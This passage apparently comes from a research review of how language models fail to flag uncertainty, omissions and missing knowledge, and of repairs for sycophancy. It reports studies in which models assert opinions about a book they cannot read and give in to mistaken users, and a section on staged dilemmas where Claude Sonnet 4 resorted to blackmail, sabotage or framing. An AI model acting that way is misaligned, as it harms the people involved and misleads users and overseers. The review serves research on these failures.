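Accuracy depended more on model size than on effort, as we would expect if the smaller models lacked the relevant facts. That would not necessarily mean they lacked the ability to reason about uncertainty, because a model that knows little about a subject can still be well calibrated if it gives wide ranges. But these models gave ranges that were too narrow. They were asked for ranges with a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the ranges contained it only 9 to 44% of the time.

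Hobor and colleagues corrected this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that widens the ranges using questions with known answers. For each of these questions, they divided the model's error by the width of its range:

s = |true value − estimate| / width

They then found the value that s stayed below for about 95% of the questions, and used it to set the width of new ranges. If that value is 1.5, an estimate of 25% with a range of 20 to 30% gets a new range of 10 to 40%. In most cases, the corrected ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

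However, the method would achieve this even if the model's original widths were random, so its success is not evidence about the model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty. A better test is whether a model gives wider ranges when its errors are larger. Renda and colleagues found that models did so for health statistics but not reliably for company finances or salaries. The models therefore seem able to estimate their uncertainty to some extent, but not on every subject.

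Training a model on invented statistics about a fictional population could help separate missing facts from missing skill. Researchers would confirm that the model can recall the statistics, then ask it to estimate combinations it hasn't seen. If it estimated these well and chose sensible ranges, its failures on real data would more likely come from missing facts. Neither study included such a control.

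### Noticing what has been left out

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best of the 14 models scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

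They propose that the difficulty comes from attention, which a language model uses to look up information in earlier tokens. Each token has a "key" that the model uses to find it, but a deleted line leaves no tokens and so no keys. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and two weaker models gained about as much or more. But the markers also showed where the gaps were, which would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty.

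The explanation can't describe a strict limit, because Claude scored over 90 on the number sequences with the same attention mechanism. A model can also avoid looking for gaps by checking whether each line of the original appears in the copy. That takes many tokens, which fits the very long reasoning that Fu and colleagues observed. A model that can run code could write a simple program to compare the two.

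Later results on AbsenceBench depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes coding agents that rebuilt several benchmarks from scratch, including AbsenceBench. Wizwand, a results site, lists scores that appear to come from this work under *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 98.6 on poems there, while Fu and colleagues had reported 72.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. On code, the older model scored 44.7 in one rebuilt version and 23.4 in another. The rebuilt versions may have been easier or contained mistakes, but with differences this large, the original scores are weak evidence that the ability is missing.

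Some of the same researchers tested newer models on text broken up by stray spaces (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *The Text Uncanny Valley*). Three worked examples in the prompt didn't help Gemini 3.0 Flash find missing lines in such text, and the paper concludes that the bottleneck lies below the level that prompting can reach. One kind of prompt, one model and one type of document are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Reasoning did help GPT-5.2, though not Gemini. On computer code, all three models tested got better at finding missing lines as more words had a space inserted after their first character. The spaces add nothing to what a model knows about the code, so some of the original failures must have come from the way the text was presented.

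In medicine, AI systems write up consultations and a second model checks the notes against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how often the checking model scored the flawed note lower (chance is 0.5). Eight simple designs for the checking model scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

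Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. They changed what the model had to check, how it answered, how many times they asked and how they worded the request, and they had a program search for better prompts. None produced a usable detector of omissions. These five failures are weaker evidence of a missing ability than five independent ones would be, because all of the tests limited the model to short answers without reasoning. The search had found a promising strategy, to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the model had no room to carry it out.

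With room to reason, the same prompt improved from 0.546 to 0.669 on notes that the search hadn't used. On the full set, it flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. A separate system that listed the facts and then judged each one scored 0.786, compared with 0.570 for a plain request to score the note. So the model was much better at checking for a given fact than at judging whether anything was missing.

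Even the best method missed most omissions. It did worst when the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, catching 4 of 57. It is debatable whether those cases count as omissions, because the note still contains the fact, though not in its proper place. When the fact appeared nowhere else in the note, the method caught 80 of 150. Human reviewers may not do better. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions.

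### A book the model couldn't read

In 2026 someone tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would admit that it didn't have a text, using Derek Winterbottom's *Doctor Fry*, a biography of an English headmaster. The book came out in 1977 in an edition of about 2,000 copies, and no digital version seems to exist. The tester claimed to be reading it and asked the model for its opinion of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

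The model searched the web, found that Fry had played for his school, and judged Winterbottom's description slightly generous. According to the tester, it got almost nothing right about what the book says. It didn't mention at any reasoning setting that it couldn't read the book. The tester then repeated the question, asking for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. At one low reasoning setting, the model reported that it had no access to the text. At the others, it gave much the same answers but called its conclusions cautious or tentative.

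The tester suggests that either the model can't tell what it doesn't know, or it can tell but training has taught it to hide this. The single admission is some evidence against the first explanation. But a request for humility might also make the model say it can't read books that it can, and the tester didn't run a matched control to check for this.

A third reading is that the model could work out that it lacks the text but doesn't consider whether it does, because the question is worded as if it knows the passage. To test the first reading, a researcher could take 100 books, half of them available to the model, and ask in a fresh conversation whether it can read each one. If neither its answers nor other methods distinguished the two groups, the first reading would become more likely.

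If the model did distinguish them, the researcher would still need to know whether it represents the lack of access while it writes about the cricket. Its written reasoning might show this. If the activations were available, the researcher could also train a probe on other books and apply it during the answer. A clear signal that the model didn't have the text, followed by a confident judgment of it, would favour the second reading, especially if versions from earlier in training more often noted that the text was missing. If the signal appeared only when someone asked about access, the third reading would fit better.

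## What the diagnosis implies for how developers fix the failure

Each of the three readings of the *Doctor Fry* answer implies a different fix. If the model can't tell which books it has the text of, a developer could give it a tool that looks this up. If it can tell but training has taught it to answer as if it had the text when it doesn't, the developer should change what training rewards. If it never checks whether it has the text, an instruction to check might be enough.

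### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Repair | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | Move the threshold or rescale stated confidence | If the scores don't separate good cases from bad ones, the model only swaps missed errors for false alarms |
| Ability present but not triggered | Add an instruction, or train the model on when to use the ability | If the ability is missing, the model may learn an imitation of it, such as objecting to sound questions |
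| Judgment made but not acted on | Change the incentives or the response format | If the model never made the judgment, it learns to express doubts that track nothing |
| Ability missing | Add new data or tools, or use a stronger model | If the ability was there all along, the developer pays for a larger model that may have the same default |

The third row includes response format because a model trained to abstain can stop abstaining when the format leaves no room for written reasoning. A failure can also have several causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on the incomplete videos when it was allowed to say "I don't know", but most of its remaining shortfall came from getting the physics wrong.

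An instruction is much easier to test than retraining, so it makes sense to try one first. But if a developer changes a default without changing what produced it, the old default may return the next time the model is trained.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an influential account of where a bad default comes from. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such hallucinations (plausible false statements) in two steps.

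The first concerns pre-training. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and uses a base model's own probabilities to sort them. If the model sorts a share e of them wrongly, the share of false statements in its own output is at least

2e − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration that pre-training tends to keep small. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A model with no information about a birthday sorts the dates about as well as chance, so e is close to one half, and nearly all the birthdays it states will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

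A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text poorly and its δ would be large. So this step explains why a base model produces falsehoods when it lacks a fact. We still need to explain why a finished assistant doesn't abstain.

The second step is about grading. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 4 of them right. Graded by accuracy, A scores 60 and B scores 64, although B also gave 36 false answers. A guess with probability p of being right adds p points on average and an abstention adds none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit,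 though its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer with invented details.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t, the same rule as in the earlier experiment with penalties. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). Model A still scores 60, while B falls to 64 − 108 = −44. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test will have little effect if every other test rewards guessing.

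The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that guessing raises scores on these tests, not that the tests taught models to guess. The Tülu models give some support to the causal claim, since abstention got worse in the training stage that rewarded correct answers. The proposed remedy is harder to support, because in the experiment with explicit penalties, models kept answering nearly every question even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points. Printing the rule in the prompt therefore won't be enough for models like these, and the new scoring would have to affect how developers train them. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow such thresholds.

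Human preferences, like benchmarks, can give models an incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees with the argument about benchmarks but adds that human annotators often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. Developers train reward models on these preferences, then use the reward models to score responses during reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn to sound certain even if every public benchmark changes its scoring.

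A more pessimistic view is that no scoring rule can solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would leave developers to manage and disclose errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program never hallucinates if it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of answers, and otherwise says "I don't know". The two claims are compatible as long as abstaining doesn't count as hallucinating. But such a program would be of little use as an assistant, and the example doesn't show how often a useful assistant would have to abstain.

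This account is about guessing and doesn't directly explain credulity. It might extend to false premises, since a model loses nothing by never questioning a premise if nearly every test question has true ones. What users reward explains sycophancy more directly.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

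The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

This account describes a change in the model's disposition, and nothing in it suggests that the model lost knowledge. Adding facts to the training data would therefore have treated the wrong problem. However, the account is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and OpenAI doesn't specify how much each change contributed.

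### Whether a repair carries over to new situations

Developers can't train a model on every kind of dubious source or mistaken user, so a fix has to work in situations the training didn't cover. Most of the recent evidence on whether fixes carry over in this way concerns conduct more broadly, such as whether a model will blackmail someone, and applies to epistemic failures only by analogy.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. The model had a goal and could advance it by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

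They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instruction before training. These responses explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much such data reduced it to about 1%.

A very different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. Training on it also improved results on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour, while training on the test-like dilemmas did not. Test-like training is therefore risky, because the original test stops detecting a problem that remains elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar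 situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. One result seems to support this. When Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting. But the rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons given for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

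Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets and reported that some carried over much better than others. Their best results therefore show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

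*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten failures, including sycophancy. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for one failure at a time and measured progress on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they largely preserved general capability. These results are encouraging, but they come from the strongest methods the agents tried, and a test of general capability may not show whether a model still accepts corrections it should accept.

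For credulity, the equivalent of the advice dataset might be conversations in which a user asks how far to trust a source and the model explains what counts for and against it. Developers would then test whether the model notices a weak source during another task, such as writing a summary.

### Sycophancy as a form of updating

A repair can also affect more of a model's behavior than the developer wants. A model should change its answer when a user points to a newer study or a search tool returns a missing fact. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad call it in-context updating when a model revises its answer in response to information in the conversation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), they asked whether giving in to a mistaken user is part of the same process.

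One experiment tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. It then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option and varied the source of the claim. In some versions, the user said "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others, the claim came from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

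Every kind of source changed some answers. Credible sources had far more influence than the user, who had somewhat more than an unqualified third party. Models also followed a source more often as the accuracy stated for it in the prompt rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. So the models responded to how well supported a claim appeared, and deference to users was only part of this. Following a textbook over one's own first answer may even be reasonable, but abandoning a correct answer because a user states a different belief is harder to defend.

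The models might still have been trying to please the user. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. The models had understood the difference, because they could use it in a separate choice where the best option depended on whether the user would see the reply.

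However, both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed any reason to please the user. Training for approval could also create a habit that persists when the user isn't watching. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. User ratings may have strengthened a general tendency to adopt what the conversation suggests, without giving the model a separate aim of winning approval.

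### When less sycophancy means more stubbornness

In a further comparison, half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. When the suggestions came from a user, Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When they came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but that test would not show that it also adopted few suggestions from a credible source.

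If these figures average over the half of the suggestions that were right and the half that were wrong, a model that adopted every right answer and no wrong ones would score 50%. Opus 5 scored 27%, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the right answers, even though they came from a credible source. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong answers to score 98%. So neither model was very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, though Sonnet 5 is harder to blame because the source was described as reliable.

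The difference between the two could reflect how readily each model changes its first answer, so Shapira and colleagues also changed the behaviour of individual models, using prompts against sycophancy and, for two open models, steering. These measures reduced adoption of the user's and the credible source's suggestions together, with a correlation of 0.87 in the leading models and 0.90 in the open ones.

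To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers removed weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If ℓ measures how improbable the model finds a particular response, setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by roughly

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

They calculated this for 512 responses in which each model gave in to a user. They then set to zero the 1,000 weights whose removal should most reduce such responses, after excluding those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. This was about one in ten million of the weights they could have removed. None of the examples they used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

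On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% instead of 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. No score on the 12 tests of general ability fell by more than 4 points. But both models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the suggested answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer.

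| Suggestion | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Right answer from the user | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the repair reduced the influence of a user's wrong answers by 35%, but it reduced the influence of right answers from reliable sources by 53%, so by this measure it did more harm than good. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, so the repair was somewhat selective.

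Shapira and colleagues then chose weights again, this time using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, 70% and 85% were the same. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped by at most 1%. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

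The shared weights might simply make a model repeat whichever answer the prompt endorses. If so, removing them should matter less when someone doubts the model's answer without suggesting another. In Llama, removing them weakened the response to such doubts by only 11 to 17%. But in Qwen it weakened the response by 34 to 41%, about as much as the response to suggested answers, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The study also used multiple-choice questions throughout, and the leading models had to reply with a single letter. They might weigh the evidence better in an ordinary conversation, where they can discuss it.

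A developer who tried prompting first would still have faced the trade-off. When prompted to consider whether the user's claims were correct, Llama gave in only 21.8% of the time, which was better than removing weights. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 57% to 36%. The same prompt barely reduced sycophancy in Qwen and lowered its score on a set of trivia questions from 40% to 22%.

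If deference to users and learning from good evidence depend on the same weights, training against credulity may also make a model resist good evidence. The study gives reason to take this risk seriously but doesn't show that it is unavoidable, because it tested prompts, steering and removing weights, but not training. Earlier steering results are mixed. Buchan's vector reduced agreement with true claims, but Genadi and colleagues halved one model's harmful reversals while hardly changing its helpful ones. Shapira and colleagues think that targeted training could separate the two behaviours. They also found that removing the weights had no consistent effect on undeserved praise for users' work or excessive validation of their views, so these may need separate fixes.

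### What to measure before and after a repair

Developers should first measure the failure itself in ordinary requests, with matched controls. If output scores are available, they should also record AUROC and the threshold offset, since both can change when users apply a different kind of pressure. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to detect sycophantic replies to simple suggestions, where it was over 99% accurate. When the user instead pushed back after the model had answered, the probe's accuracy was 51%, about chance. Its AUROC was still 0.79, so it could rank the replies fairly well, but its old threshold no longer worked.

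The second measurement is how often the model updates when the evidence warrants it. Suppose a model adopts 60% of users' unsupported false claims and 90% of well-supported corrections. One repair changes these figures to 20% and 88%, and another to 20% and 50%. A test with only false claims would give both repairs the same score. The test should therefore include true and false claims, each with strong support in some versions and weak support in others. It should also cover both questions the model gets right by itself and questions it gets wrong.

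Fixing the failure also requires deciding which changes of answer are warranted. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for calling a response sycophantic. The user must express a belief or preference, the response must move towards it, and the move must make the response epistemically worse, for example by dropping a caveat or leaving a false premise unexamined. Without the third condition, a model that accepted a good correction would count as sycophantic. They have tried the rule on only 48 items, and the third condition needs careful judgment. Shapira and colleagues suggest judging by the support available when the model answered, since a claim is sometimes false despite good evidence or true without any.

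For guessing and overconfidence, the developer can set several confidence targets, such as 50%, 75% and 90%, and record how often the model answers and how often it is wrong at each one. As the target rises, the model should answer less often, and more of its answers should be right. A model that has only become more cautious will abstain more at every target without adjusting to the target. Reliability and resolution scores show whether its stated confidence has also improved.

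Some of the tests should differ from the training data in subject, response format and length of conversation. The developer should never train on these tests or on close copies. General capability tests are worth running too, but they would have missed the damage to Llama's use of reliable sources.

Finally, the developer should repeat the measurements as training continues. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them, so a developer who tested only once, early in training, would have missed the increase.
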